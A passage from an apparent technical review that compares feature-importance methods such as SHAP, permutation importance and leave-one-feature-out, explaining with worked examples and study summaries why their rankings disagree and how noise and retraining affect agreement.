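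A follow-up, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), defines the ratio differently, using only the averages and the spread of the feature and the output. Shuffling a feature's values would leave that score unchanged, so the formula as printed can't measure how the feature relates to the output. The 0.82 therefore deserves little weight.

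The 2025 study also tested how well models predict using only the top eight features from each method. The new ratio came last of seven methods, with an average accuracy of 62% compared with 77% for permutation importance.

### Where leave-one-feature-out appears

Comparisons that cover many datasets rarely include LOFO, probably because it requires retraining the model for each feature. Burk and colleagues note that retraining becomes a problem with many features or slow learning algorithms. The software-defect study, for example, needed 9,000 tuned models for its five classifiers, 18 datasets and 100 resamples. If each dataset had 20 features, LOFO would have required another 180,000 models.

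Some recent work does examine LOFO, often with different aims. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a simulation study that covers LOFO, SHAP and SAGE. It also defines a single-feature measure, which compares a model trained on one feature alone with a constant prediction. Under squared error, if the fitted models approach the best possible ones, LOFO approaches the improvement in prediction from adding the feature to all the others, and the single-feature measure approaches the improvement from using it alone. The two measures can therefore rank features differently however much data there is.

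Tabular foundation models could make LOFO easier to test. They are pretrained on many tables and can predict from a new one without retraining, so leaving out a feature may only require running the model again on the smaller table.

*Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) compares how efficiently two methods detect that a feature matters at all. One is LOFO, and the other checks whether a feature and the label are still related after accounting for the other features. Two methods could do this equally well and still rank the important features differently.

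*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes an approach by Gan and colleagues that avoids most of the retraining by training many small models, each on a random subset of the rows and features. To get a prediction without income, you average the predictions of the small models trained without it. If each small model uses a tenth of the features, nine-tenths of the models are available for this. LOFO scores then take almost no extra computation, but they describe this kind of ensemble, so a bank that wants LOFO scores for its existing gradient-boosted model still has to retrain it.

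### Measured running times

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found that ablation ran a median of 9.3 times faster than KernelSHAP, which ran a median of 37 times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. Prediction counts would suggest a larger gap between ablation and KernelSHAP, since ablation needs one pass for each of the 21 to 140 columns and KernelSHAP had a budget of 3,000. The difference may be because they timed each method at the point where its scores seemed to settle. They couldn't calculate their version of the Shapley value exactly, which they prove is intractable in general, even for a linear model on a single table.

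Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest that ablation, which is faster, can often replace the Shapley estimators. Their results support this for regression, but for classification ablation may rank the features differently.

The decomposition in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* took between 0.01 and 11 seconds per model on a laptop. It took about 3.5 seconds for the 81-feature dataset, so the computing time that kept this dataset out of the comparison was presumably SHAP's. Sengupta and colleagues report 0.17 seconds for their ratio, 12.9 for LIME and 24.9 for SHAP. Those times make the ratio 76 times faster than LIME, although they state about 40 times in the text.

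### Why some studies find high agreement and others almost none

| Study | Data and models | Methods compared | Agreement | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajbahadur and colleagues | 18 software-defect datasets, 5 classifiers | SHAP and permutation importance | Kendall 0.5 to 1, usually the same top feature | Removed correlated features first |
| Rajbahadur and colleagues | Same | Built-in scores of the 5 classifiers | Kendall's W 0.13 to 0.70, with 0.20 expected by chance | Compares different models |
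| Flora and colleagues | 2 weather datasets, 4 models, 30 or 113 features | Many methods, including SHAP and permutation importance | 6 of the top 10 shared, 2 or 3 in the same position | Average over many pairs |
| Levi-Yosefi and colleagues | 4 databases, 8 tasks, 16 models, 21 to 140 columns | Ablation and two Shapley estimators | Mostly high for regression, lower for classification | Shared removal rule |
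| *Generalized Functional ANOVA* | 5 datasets, 8 to 14 features | Main effects and three SHAP estimators | Mean Spearman 0.91 to 0.93, lowest 0.76 | Tests the paper's own method |
| Sengupta and colleagues | 29 benchmarks, but not stated for these figures | Correlation impact ratio with SHAP and with LIME | Kendall 0.82 and 0.51 | Tests the paper's own method, formula unclear |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 41 datasets, 82 models (agreement reported for 38 datasets, 76 models) | Six tools | Mostly near zero with many features, scattered with few | Possible coding fault |

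How closely rankings agree seems to depend most on which methods are compared. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP estimate similar quantities for the same model, and their rankings are almost identical. Main effects and SHAP values summarize the same output differently, and their rankings are still close. The built-in scores of five classifiers use different formulas and describe different models, and their rankings agree little more than they would by chance.

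Methods can agree even when a dataset has many features. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found high agreement on regression tasks with up to 140 features, using methods that removed features by the same rule and giving features with nearly equal scores the same rank. Agreement also doesn't depend only on the type of task. They found less agreement on classification tasks, but the software-defect study, which used only classification, found strong agreement between SHAP and permutation importance.

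The near-zero agreement between the six tools is the hardest result to explain, because it probably extends to the software-defect datasets in the many-feature group, most of which are from NASA. Two of Rajbahadur and colleagues' datasets, JM1 and PC5, are also from NASA. SHAP and permutation importance had strong Kendall correlations on both, although their top three features matched less well on PC5 than on most other datasets.

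The contrast might come from how the rankings were prepared. Rajbahadur and colleagues removed correlated features, combined scores from 100 models and let features with similar scores share a rank, while the six-tool study ranked features using single models. The other possibility is that the six-tool study miscalculated its correlations. One way to check is to train one set of models on the NASA data, rank their features with SHAP and permutation importance, and then add the three preparation steps one at a time. If the two methods already agree before any step is added, a miscalculation becomes the more likely explanation.

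## Why do methods rank the features of the same model differently?

Even if a model has learned the true rule perfectly and we can calculate every importance score exactly, SHAP, permutation importance and LOFO may rank the features differently, mainly because correlated features and interactions affect their scores differently. Rankings for real models can also differ because shuffling correlated features creates rows unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions for those rows can distort the scores.

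### Correlated features

Suppose the label follows this rule, and the model has learned its three coefficients exactly:

y = 1.0x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.8x₃ + noise

Each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, and x₃ is independent of both.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that a feature's permutation importance in a linear model depends only on its own coefficient and variance, whatever its correlation with other features. Under squared error, a feature with coefficient b and variance 1 scores 2b², so the three features here score 2.00, 1.62 and 1.28.

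The marginal SHAP value of a feature in this model is its coefficient times its value. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is 0.798, so mean absolute SHAP is 0.798 times the coefficient, which gives 0.80 for x₁, 0.72 for x₂ and 0.64 for x₃. Both methods rank the features in that order.

LOFO gives a different order. Without x₁, the retrained model can use x₂ to predict most of what x₁ contributed. It doubles the coefficient on x₂ from 0.9 to 1.8 and loses only the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the general formula for a linear model, which is b² times the feature's leftover variance once the other features are known:

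x₁: 1.0² × 0.19 = 0.19

x₂: 0.9² × 0.19 = 0.15

x₃: 0.8² × 1 = 0.64

LOFO therefore ranks the features in the order x₃, x₁, x₂. This ranking has a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with the ranking shared by the other two methods, although all three methods describe the same model without error.

This also happens at correlations below 0.9. With the same coefficients, x₃ overtakes x₂ in the LOFO ranking once the correlation between x₁ and x₂ exceeds about 0.46, and it overtakes x₁ once the correlation exceeds 0.6.

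LOFO's ranking is the right one for an analyst who wants to save money by no longer collecting one feature, because dropping x₂ reduces accuracy the least. But as with the perfectly correlated pair described earlier, LOFO's single-feature scores don't show the effect of dropping both correlated features. Removing x₁ and x₂ together would raise the squared error by 3.43, more than five times the increase from removing x₃.

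### Is the low score a distortion?

Verdinelli and Wasserman call LOFO's low scores for correlated features "correlation distortion", because a user could wrongly conclude that the model barely depends on x₁. They recommend dividing each LOFO score by the feature's leftover variance. This gives 1.00, 0.81 and 0.64 in our example and restores the order of the coefficients. However, dividing by 0.19 also multiplies any error in the estimated score by about five.

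Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the low score isn't always a distortion. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap as predictors of its price. A score should discount that overlap if it is meant to measure what each feature adds to the other, but not if it is meant to show which features are useful predictors.

Some researchers have recommended Shapley values as a solution because they share credit among correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that the Shapley value for predictive performance, which is conditional SAGE, is a weighted average of LOFO scores over smaller models. For x₁, half of the weight goes to models that include x₂, where removing x₁ lowers performance by only 0.19. The other half goes to models without x₂, where removing x₁ lowers performance by 3.28 because x₁ was also serving as a proxy for x₂. The average is 1.73, and the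 same calculation gives 1.70 for x₂ and 0.64 for x₃.

This puts x₁ and x₂ back on top, but it nearly erases the difference between them. Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe extreme cases where sharing credit goes wrong. Suppose ten features are identical, the first has a coefficient of 0 and the other nine have coefficients of 1. The Shapley value splits the explained variance of 81 equally, so the first feature gets 8.1 although the rule doesn't use it. If only the first feature has a nonzero coefficient, it gets a tenth of the credit it would get if the features were independent. LOFO gives the first feature zero in both cases.

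Exact copies are an awkward test because a rule that uses one copy can't be distinguished from a rule that uses another. Verdinelli and Wasserman's broader objection is harder to dismiss. Most of the smaller models predict badly, and it isn't clear why a feature's contribution to them should count. One answer, based on a case from Covert and colleagues' work on SAGE, is that a feature is useful as a backup if another becomes unavailable. That is a good reason to use the Shapley value when planning for missing data, but it doesn't make x₁ and x₂ nearly equally important in the original model.

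### Interactions

The second example has no correlation at all. The three features are independent standard normal variables, and the model has learned this rule:

y = x₁x₂ + 0.7x₃

Shuffling either x₁ or x₂ destroys the whole product, so each has a permutation score of 2, compared with 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 for x₃.

SHAP gives each of the two features half of their product because it averages over the order in which we learn them. If we learn x₁ first, the expected value of the product stays at zero, because x₂ averages zero. Learning x₂ then changes it to x₁x₂. The reverse order gives x₁ the whole product instead. The mean absolute value of the product is 0.798² = 0.64, so mean absolute SHAP is 0.32 for each of x₁ and x₂, and 0.56 for x₃. SHAP therefore ranks x₃ first, whereas permutation importance ranks it last.

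The table gives the scores for both examples. Conditional and marginal SAGE are the same in the second one because its features are independent.

| Method | Correlation example (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Interaction example (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.00, 1.62, 1.28 | 2.00, 2.00, 0.98 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80, 0.72, 0.64 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.56 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38, 0.31, 1.28 | 2.00, 2.00, 0.98 |
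| LOFO | 0.19, 0.15, 0.64 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.49 |
| SAGE, conditional | 1.73, 1.70, 0.64 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 |

In the first example, SHAP and permutation importance agree and LOFO differs, while in the second, SHAP differs from the other two, which agree. The method that differs is not always the same, which is one reason results from a single dataset transfer so poorly.

The coefficient of 0.7 isn't a special choice. SHAP and permutation importance disagree about x₃ for any coefficient between about 0.40 and 1.

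*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) explains this pattern by splitting a model's output into effects of single features and effects of combinations. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, while permutation importance credits the whole interaction to every one of them. A third score, based on how much the average prediction varies with one feature, ignores interactions. In a random forest trained on hourly bicycle rental data, the working-day feature matters mostly because it changes the effect of the hour. It ranked second under permutation importance and fourth under SHAP, and the third score gave it no importance.

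Laberge and colleagues prove that the three scores are identical if a model has no interactions. Correlated features alone can't make the scores differ, because all three methods remove features marginally. That fits our first example, where SHAP and permutation importance gave the same order despite a correlation of 0.9.

However, their proof covers the average squared SHAP value, whereas most software reports the average absolute value. This difference can change the ranking even without interactions or correlation. Suppose a bankruptcy flag is present in 1% of rows and adds 10 to the prediction, and an independent standard normal feature has a coefficient of 0.5. Permutation importance ranks the flag first (1.98 versus 0.50) because squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects, but mean absolute SHAP ranks it second (0.20 versus 0.40).

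### Rows that don't occur in the data

In both examples the model follows the true rule everywhere, including for rows that never occur. A real model learns the rule only where it has training data. In the correlation example, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of real rows, but in 34% of the rows we create by shuffling one of them.

To see how much this affects rankings, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of ten features with known coefficients. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and they varied the correlation between two of those five. They trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 rows, and repeated the simulation 50 times. When the features were independent, the rankings from all three types of model were correct. With a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from the linear models were still correct, but those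 from the forests and neural networks placed the correlated pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

They found the reason in a smaller simulation, where the label depended on x₁ but not on the correlated feature x₂. Shuffling x₂ moved many rows into regions where one feature was high and the other low. The forest had almost no training rows there, so each tree used the average from a neighbouring region, and which one depended on the tree's splits. Some trees' predictions therefore changed with x₂ in these regions, which made x₂ look important even though it was irrelevant.

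More data slowly reduces the excess importance given to correlated features. In another version of the ten-feature simulation, the excess disappeared for weakly correlated features as the sample grew, but strongly correlated features still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

This error raises the permutation importance of correlated features, while LOFO lowers their scores, so the error widens the gap between the two methods. Marginal SHAP also mixes values from different rows, but in many combinations, so the error need not affect the SHAP and permutation rankings equally. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also consider unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose several restricted alternatives in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

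A reasonable reply to this criticism is that the predictions for strange rows still come from the model, so a score that includes them describes the model correctly. The forest does respond to x₂ in the empty regions, even though the label doesn't depend on x₂. A bank that worries about data-entry errors, or about applicants unlike its past customers, would want to know this.

The reply is weaker if the bank wants to know what drives its decisions about ordinary applicants. Two models could make the same prediction for every realistic applicant and still have different permutation rankings, because their predictions differ for unrealistic combinations of features. The ranking would then depend on predictions that have no effect on the bank's decisions.

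Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation, retraining without the feature, or training a simpler model to imitate the original. The first two avoid most of the unrealistic rows, but they also change what the score measures. In the correlation example, the model extrapolates perfectly, so unrealistic rows cause no prediction errors, yet switching from ordinary to conditional permutation still moves x₃ from last place to first. On real data, an analyst can't tell from the new ranking how much of the change comes from more realistic rows and how much from a different definition of importance.

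### One quantity, several procedures

Conditional permutation and LOFO rank the features identically in both examples, although conditional permutation keeps the model fixed and LOFO retrains it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that, under squared error, both methods estimate the same quantity, apart from a factor of two. This quantity, the total Sobol' index, is how much the error of the best possible model rises when the feature becomes unavailable.

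They list several ways to estimate this index:

- Retrain without the feature and compare the two losses, as LOFO does.
- Keep the model, draw many replacement values that fit the other features, average the predictions for each row, and then calculate the rise in loss.
- Keep the model, draw one replacement value per row, calculate the rise in loss and halve it.

All three give 0.19 for x₁ in the correlation example. With k draws per row, the rise in loss is (1 + 1/k) times the index, so it is twice the index with one draw and 1% too large with 100 draws.

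The index can be written without labels, as the average squared difference between the predictions of the full model and those of the best model without the feature. So a method that uses labels and one that doesn't can measure the same thing. This equality holds only for the best possible model. It fails for the bank model that relies on a coincidence in its training rows, because the branch feature changes that model's predictions without improving them.

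Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that researchers should classify methods by estimand and treat retraining, shuffling and averaging as details of estimation. Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, however, treats LOFO and conditional permutation as different kinds of method because only LOFO retrains the model.

Both views are correct, but for different purposes. A scientist who uses the model to learn about the world can treat the two methods as competing estimates of the same number. This doesn't work for an auditor reporting on a particular deployed model, because the retrained model is a different model and may have different weaknesses.

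Experiments by Reyero Lobo and colleagues support the first view. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 5,000 generated rows with ten correlated features and a rule that included a squared term and an interaction. Methods with the same estimand gave similar scores even when one retrained the model and another didn't. These methods also gave similar scores and rankings on real bicycle rental data, although the scores from retraining varied more between repeats.

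Permutation importance and LOFO estimate different quantities, so more data wouldn't remove their disagreement in the correlation example. In any comparison of the two on correlated data, their disagreement reflects both this difference and estimation error.

### Which features should score zero?

Since researchers disagree about what importance means, Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose one condition they think every method should meet. Their "minimal axiom" requires a feature to score zero if and only if it is independent of the label given all the other features, meaning that it adds no information about the label beyond what they provide.

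LOFO, conditional permutation, ordinary permutation importance and marginal SAGE satisfy the axiom. Conditional SAGE doesn't, and neither does the score that compares a model trained on one feature with a constant prediction, because both give importance to a feature that only duplicates information from the others. The assessment doesn't cover mean absolute SHAP, but the same reasoning suggests that the marginal version satisfies the axiom and the conditional version doesn't.

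The result for ordinary permutation importance is surprising, because shuffling a feature ignores the others. Ewald and colleagues had argued that permutation importance can't detect whether a feature adds information beyond the rest. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that training already takes the other features into account. The best possible model doesn't use a feature that adds nothing beyond the rest, so shuffling that feature can't change the model's predictions.

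They tested this on the bicycle rental data, where they argue that the year adds nothing to the other features. Permutation importance and the other methods that meet the axiom scored the year at about zero, while conditional SAGE and the single-feature scores didn't. The results were the same for an artificial feature that correlated with the real ones but had no effect of its own.

This guarantee applies to the best possible model, or to one that approaches it as the data grows. The forest that responded to an irrelevant feature in Hooker and Mentch's simulation had only 200 training rows, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee. A permutation score above zero in a small, strongly correlated dataset is therefore weak evidence that the feature adds anything. Even when the guarantee holds, shuffling can exaggerate the importance of features that do matter.

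The axiom also requires that no feature be an exact function of the others, because then each might add nothing even though they matter together. The rule must also affect the label's average value. A feature that changes only how widely the label varies carries information about the label, but a model that predicts averages won't use it.

Even where these assumptions hold, the axiom determines only which features score zero. All three features in the correlation example add information, so permutation importance and LOFO both satisfy the axiom while ranking the features in very different orders. The axiom may provide most of what an analyst needs for feature selection, but it does not determine how to rank the features that remain.

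### Does agreement return when the cause is removed?

If correlation and interactions cause disagreement, reducing them should bring the rankings closer together. *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models* (Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan, 2018) was an early test of this for correlation, using 15 software-defect datasets. It compared nine built-in scores for logistic regression and random forests, including permutation importance but not SHAP or LOFO.

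One of the nine, Type II analysis of variance, is close to LOFO. It measures how much a feature improves a regression that already includes all the others. Using data from the Eclipse programming tool, Jiarpakdee and colleagues started with the total number of lines of code and added up to 12 strongly correlated features. The Type II score for lines of code fell by 95%, while its permutation score in a random forest fell by only 19% or 26%, depending on how the software scaled it. The two scores come from different models, but the contrast is what we would expect from the correlation example.

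They then removed features from all 15 datasets until no pair had a Spearman correlation above 0.7 and no feature was easy to predict from the rest. One version of the Type II score and the forest's built-in Gini score never had the same top feature before the removal, but they did on 47% of the datasets afterwards. Agreement among the versions of the Type II score rose from 27–40% of datasets to 87–100%. The models' performance fell by less than five percentage points.

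Shorter lists can't explain all of this improvement, because two unrelated rankings of ten features would have the same top feature only 10% of the time. The study's broadest finding is that any two of the nine scores shared at least one of their top three features on 87–100% of the datasets. This is weaker evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings of ten features would do so 71% of the time.

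Interactions need a different treatment, because removing a feature that interacts with others can remove something the model needs. Laberge and colleagues instead use a decision tree to divide the rows into regions where the model has as few interactions as possible, then rank the features separately in each region.

In our interaction example, splitting the rows once by the sign of x₂ is enough to make the two methods rank the features the same way. Among rows where x₂ is positive, raising x₁ always raises the prediction, so most of the product now counts as an effect of x₁ alone. The permutation scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ become 2.00, 0.73 and 0.98, and the mean absolute SHAP scores become 0.64, 0.19 and 0.56. Both methods now rank x₁ first, x₃ second and x₂ third. The rows where x₂ is negative give the same result.

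But x₁ and x₂ have identical roles in the rule, and x₂ comes last only because we split on it. If we split on x₁ instead, the methods agree that x₁ comes last. The methods do agree within each region, but their rankings there leave out the part of x₂'s importance that the split accounts for, so a report has to include both the rankings and the definitions of the regions.

Laberge and colleagues tested the approach on six datasets with 60 random forests and gradient-boosted models. Regions can reduce disagreement just because predictions vary less within them, which makes all the scores smaller. To check for this, they compared their trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's predictions. The ordinary trees shrank the scores most, but the trees designed to reduce interactions left less disagreement. This is good evidence that interactions were a cause of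 the disagreement. But the study measured distances between scores, not ranks, so it doesn't show how often the order of the features changed.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) extended the method to correlation in *GRANITE* by choosing regions where the features are less dependent on one another. They tested it on the hourly bicycle data with gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. After up to three levels of splits, the difference between ordinary and conditional permutation importance fell to 2–5% of its original size. When they chose regions to reduce interactions instead, the difference between permutation importance and a score that ignores interactions fell to 3–6%. Some of these reductions may come from the scores themselves getting smaller.

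Three levels of splits can produce eight regions, each with its own ranking. Herbinger and colleagues note that the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and holidays. When effects change smoothly, the method may need so many regions that the results are hard to read.

R-LOCO, the method introduced in *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025), measures how much removing each feature from the model raises the loss on each row. It then groups rows with similar results and averages the scores within each group. In one simulation, the label depended on two features in half of the rows and on two different features in the other half. R-LOCO identified the two relevant features for a given row with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for ordinary LOFO and 41% for local SHAP values. This shows how much a global ranking can miss, but it isn't evidence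 about whether methods agree, because R-LOCO forms regions where the model behaves consistently, not regions where different methods agree.

Another option is to group features instead of rows, then rank the groups. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreement between the methods they study, so putting interacting features in the same group removes it. In both of our examples, SHAP, permutation importance and LOFO all rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃ when the pair is treated as one feature, but the ranking no longer shows whether x₁ or x₂ matters more.

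## How much disagreement comes from sampling and retraining?

Importance scores are estimates, so the same method can rank the same features differently from one run to the next. This noise lowers the agreement between two methods even if they measure the same thing. More computation removes some of this noise, but retraining the model can still reorder features with similar scores.

### Three sources of noise

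Some disagreement comes from randomness in the method. Permutation importance depends on the random shuffle, and KernelSHAP depends on which feature sets and background rows it samples, but TreeSHAP makes no random draws. The choice of scoring rows also matters, since a different 1,000 loans would give slightly different averages. Finally, retraining can change the model, because a random forest samples rows and features and a neural network starts from random weights. New training rows change almost any model.

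You can measure one source of disagreement by repeating that step while holding the other two fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* did this for KernelSHAP's own draws on the breast-cancer data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. It counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of runs. With one neural network and 20 different background samples of 50 rows, 11% of pairs were unstable. Using 200 background rows reduced this to 4%. Across 20 networks trained from different seeds, 87% of pairs were unstable. Retraining didn't dominate like this on the income and financial-distress data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

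The 2024 diabetes study by Ribeiro and colleagues was an early comparison of the effect of scoring rows. SHAP was the most stable of the six tools and LOFO the least. In separate runs, SHAP's ranking changed only when the perturbation exceeded 30%.

However, the smallest perturbation must have been much larger than the paper describes. It was meant to change only 4% of the rows, which can lower accuracy by at most four percentage points, but the neural network's accuracy fell from 74% to 57% and its AUC fell to 0.51, which is about chance. Once the model no longer predicts the labels, there is little for a loss-based score to measure, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary variation between samples. Drawing new test rows at random with replacement would be a better test.

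### How noise lowers measured agreement

A method's self-agreement is the correlation between its rankings from two repeats of the analysis. It limits how closely the method can agree with any other.

Suppose method A gives feature j the score aⱼ = αⱼ + eⱼ, where αⱼ is the score it would give with unlimited data and computation, and eⱼ is noise. Method B likewise gives bⱼ = βⱼ + uⱼ. Assume eⱼ and uⱼ are unrelated to each other and to αⱼ and βⱼ. All variances and correlations below are across features.

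A repeat of method A has the same true scores but new noise, so the two runs share only the variance of α:

Self-agreement of A = Var(α) / [Var(α) + Var(e)]

The noise doesn't affect the covariance between the two methods, which is still Cov(α, β). But it does increase the variances in the denominator of the correlation:

Corr(a, b) = Cov(α, β) / √[Var(a) × Var(b)]

Substituting the self-agreements gives

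Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(self-agreement of A × self-agreement of B)

If the self-agreements are 0.7 and 0.8, two methods with identical true rankings would have an observed correlation of about √(0.7 × 0.8), or 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.75 would therefore be no evidence that the methods measure different things. An observed correlation of 0.45 would suggest a true correlation of about 0.6 (0.45 / 0.75), so noise alone couldn't explain the disagreement.

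The formula is exact for Pearson correlations between scores under these assumptions, and approximate for Spearman. It doesn't apply directly to top-k overlap. With few features, the self-agreements are uncertain, and the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

The repeats also have to match the comparison. If SHAP and permutation importance explain the same trained model, a quirk of that model moves both rankings together and doesn't lower their agreement. Their self-agreement should therefore come from repeats with the model held fixed, since repeats with retraining would overcorrect. LOFO is different because it trains extra models, and the randomness in that training affects only LOFO's ranking.

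Averaging the scores from k independent repeats raises a self-agreement of r to

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Averaging ten repeats raises the two reliabilities from 0.7 to 0.96 and from 0.8 to 0.98, so the highest correlation we could expect rises from 0.75 to 0.97. This works only if every source of noise that matters is drawn afresh in each repeat. Averaging ten shuffles of the same loans reduces the noise from shuffling, but the result still depends on which loans the bank happened to use.

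The formula also applies to the near-zero correlations between six tools on 41 datasets. If the true rankings were identical, an observed correlation of 0.1 would require self-agreements of only about 0.1. That study didn't report self-agreement, but noise that severe seems unlikely for methods such as TreeSHAP.

### Certifying the top of a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker developed tests for analysts who only want to know whether the top-ranked features belong at the top. The tests treat each score as an average of many random draws, so its error is roughly normal and the analyst can estimate its standard error.

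The test checks whether the top-ranked feature's true score is higher than every other feature's. Because the analyst picked this feature for having the highest observed score, the test has to allow for the possibility that it ranked first by chance. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, the gap between the top two scores, divided by the gap's standard error, must exceed the usual two-sided threshold, which is 1.645 for an error rate of 10%.

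Suppose income scores 0.30 and age scores 0.25, each from 400 draws and with a standard error of 0.02. The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.028, which gives a ratio of 1.77, so income passes. The procedure then tests age against the features below it and continues down the list until a test fails. If it certifies K places, the probability that all K are correct is at least 90%. A second version certifies which features belong in the top k, but not their order. It requires each feature in the set to beat every feature outside it.

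If the top k fail the test, the analyst can continue sampling. But checking after every batch and stopping at the first success would produce too many false certificates. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways to avoid this:

- StableSHAP estimates how many draws the uncertain pair needs, discards that pair's old draws and tests it again on new ones.
- SPRT-SHAP keeps all the draws but uses a stricter test that allows for checking at any time. It suits KernelSHAP, which uses the same draws for every feature.

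For StableSHAP, the number of draws per feature is

n = (z / gap)² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

where z is the threshold and σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of single draws for the two features. In the income and age example, each is 0.4, so n is about 350. If the gap were half as large, n would be about 1,400. Features that are nearly tied can therefore exhaust any budget, and both algorithms stop without a certificate when they reach a limit.

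Goldwasser and Hooker tested the methods on neural networks for five datasets, explaining 30 predictions from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. They treated the most common ranking as correct. StableSHAP's highest error rate for any prediction equaled the rate it was set to, at both 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP's error rate never exceeded 8% at either setting, but it almost never certified the order of the top five features for every prediction within its budget.

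StableSHAP's error rates reached the limit, and its guarantee may be weaker than it appears. Each test uses new draws, so it is independent of the last, but repeated testing makes it more likely that a wrong order will eventually pass.

On the German credit data, with a 5% error rate, the tests couldn't certify even the top feature in ordinary SHAP rankings for more than a quarter of the predictions.

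These experiments cover only local explanations. The theory extends to permutation importance and other global averages, where each scored row counts as a draw. A certificate would apply to new loans from the same population, but only for the model the bank has already trained. The certificate also requires the features' scores to be independent, which they aren't if every feature is scored on the same rows. The tests stayed within their error limits for KernelSHAP, whose scores are also dependent, but global scores would need a separate check.

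### Models that predict equally well

Two models with almost the same accuracy can rely on different features. A Rashomon set is a collection of such near-equivalent models, containing every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) did an early study, *Can we Agree?*, of how the amount of data affects SHAP agreement within these sets. For each of five datasets, they chose the three best performers from 17 types of model, trained them on samples that doubled in size from 16 rows, and compared their SHAP scores. Explanations varied widely below 128 rows. On the COMPAS, diabetes and Framingham heart datasets, the explanations agreed more as the sample grew.

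Part of this convergence is built in, because Poiret and colleagues defined the consensus as the models' own average at the largest sample size. The other two datasets showed no clear trend. On one, an easy student dataset, the models agreed almost from the start. On the other, German credit, none of the models predicted much better than chance, so they hardly qualify as a set of good models. On the diabetes data, explanations also agreed well at some very small sample sizes, when the models still predicted poorly. The 128-row figure describes only these experiments, so having that many rows does not make a ranking safe.

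*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that if near-equivalent models order two features in opposite ways, no ranking can be faithful to every model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose one credit model relies more on income and another relies more on debt-to-income ratio. A single ranking that puts either feature first will be wrong about one of the models. The ranking can avoid this by changing with the model, which makes it unstable, or by declaring a tie, which leaves it incomplete.

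The proof takes only a few lines, and the result is close to common sense. How often near-equivalent models disagree about the order of a pair of features matters more in practice. They disagree only when the features are both correlated and similarly important. In the paper's lending data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because the model relied on age about three times as much.

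### How often do rankings flip?

The paper trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and computed mean absolute SHAP on a fixed set of rows. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the retrainings. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

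These figures count datasets with at least one unstable pair, and a dataset with many features has more pairs that could be unstable. The pair may also be near the bottom of the ranking, where a swap hardly matters. The survey therefore doesn't show how often the top features change.

The paper calls its 68% share of affected datasets a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. It puts the chance of detecting such a pair at 60% in one place and 32% in another. But 20 models can also produce false alarms. A pair that truly flips 5% of the time will exceed the 10% threshold in about 8% of 20-model experiments. With 20 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is about 79%. The true share of affected datasets could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

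On the breast-cancer data, 41% of pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance. The paper suggests that SHAP is more stable because it averages over many combinations of features. Permutation importance also has shuffling noise, which TreeSHAP lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

Changing the data split inflated these figures too. In the main breast-cancer experiment, each seed used a different train-test split, and 37% of pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP, compared with 23% when the split was fixed. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test rows, but a new split also changes the training rows, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

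Even the 37% figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because a pair counts as unstable if it flips in just over a tenth of runs. On average, any two of the 50 models ordered 36.6 of the 435 pairs differently. That corresponds to a Kendall self-agreement of 0.83, so most pairs kept their order after retraining.

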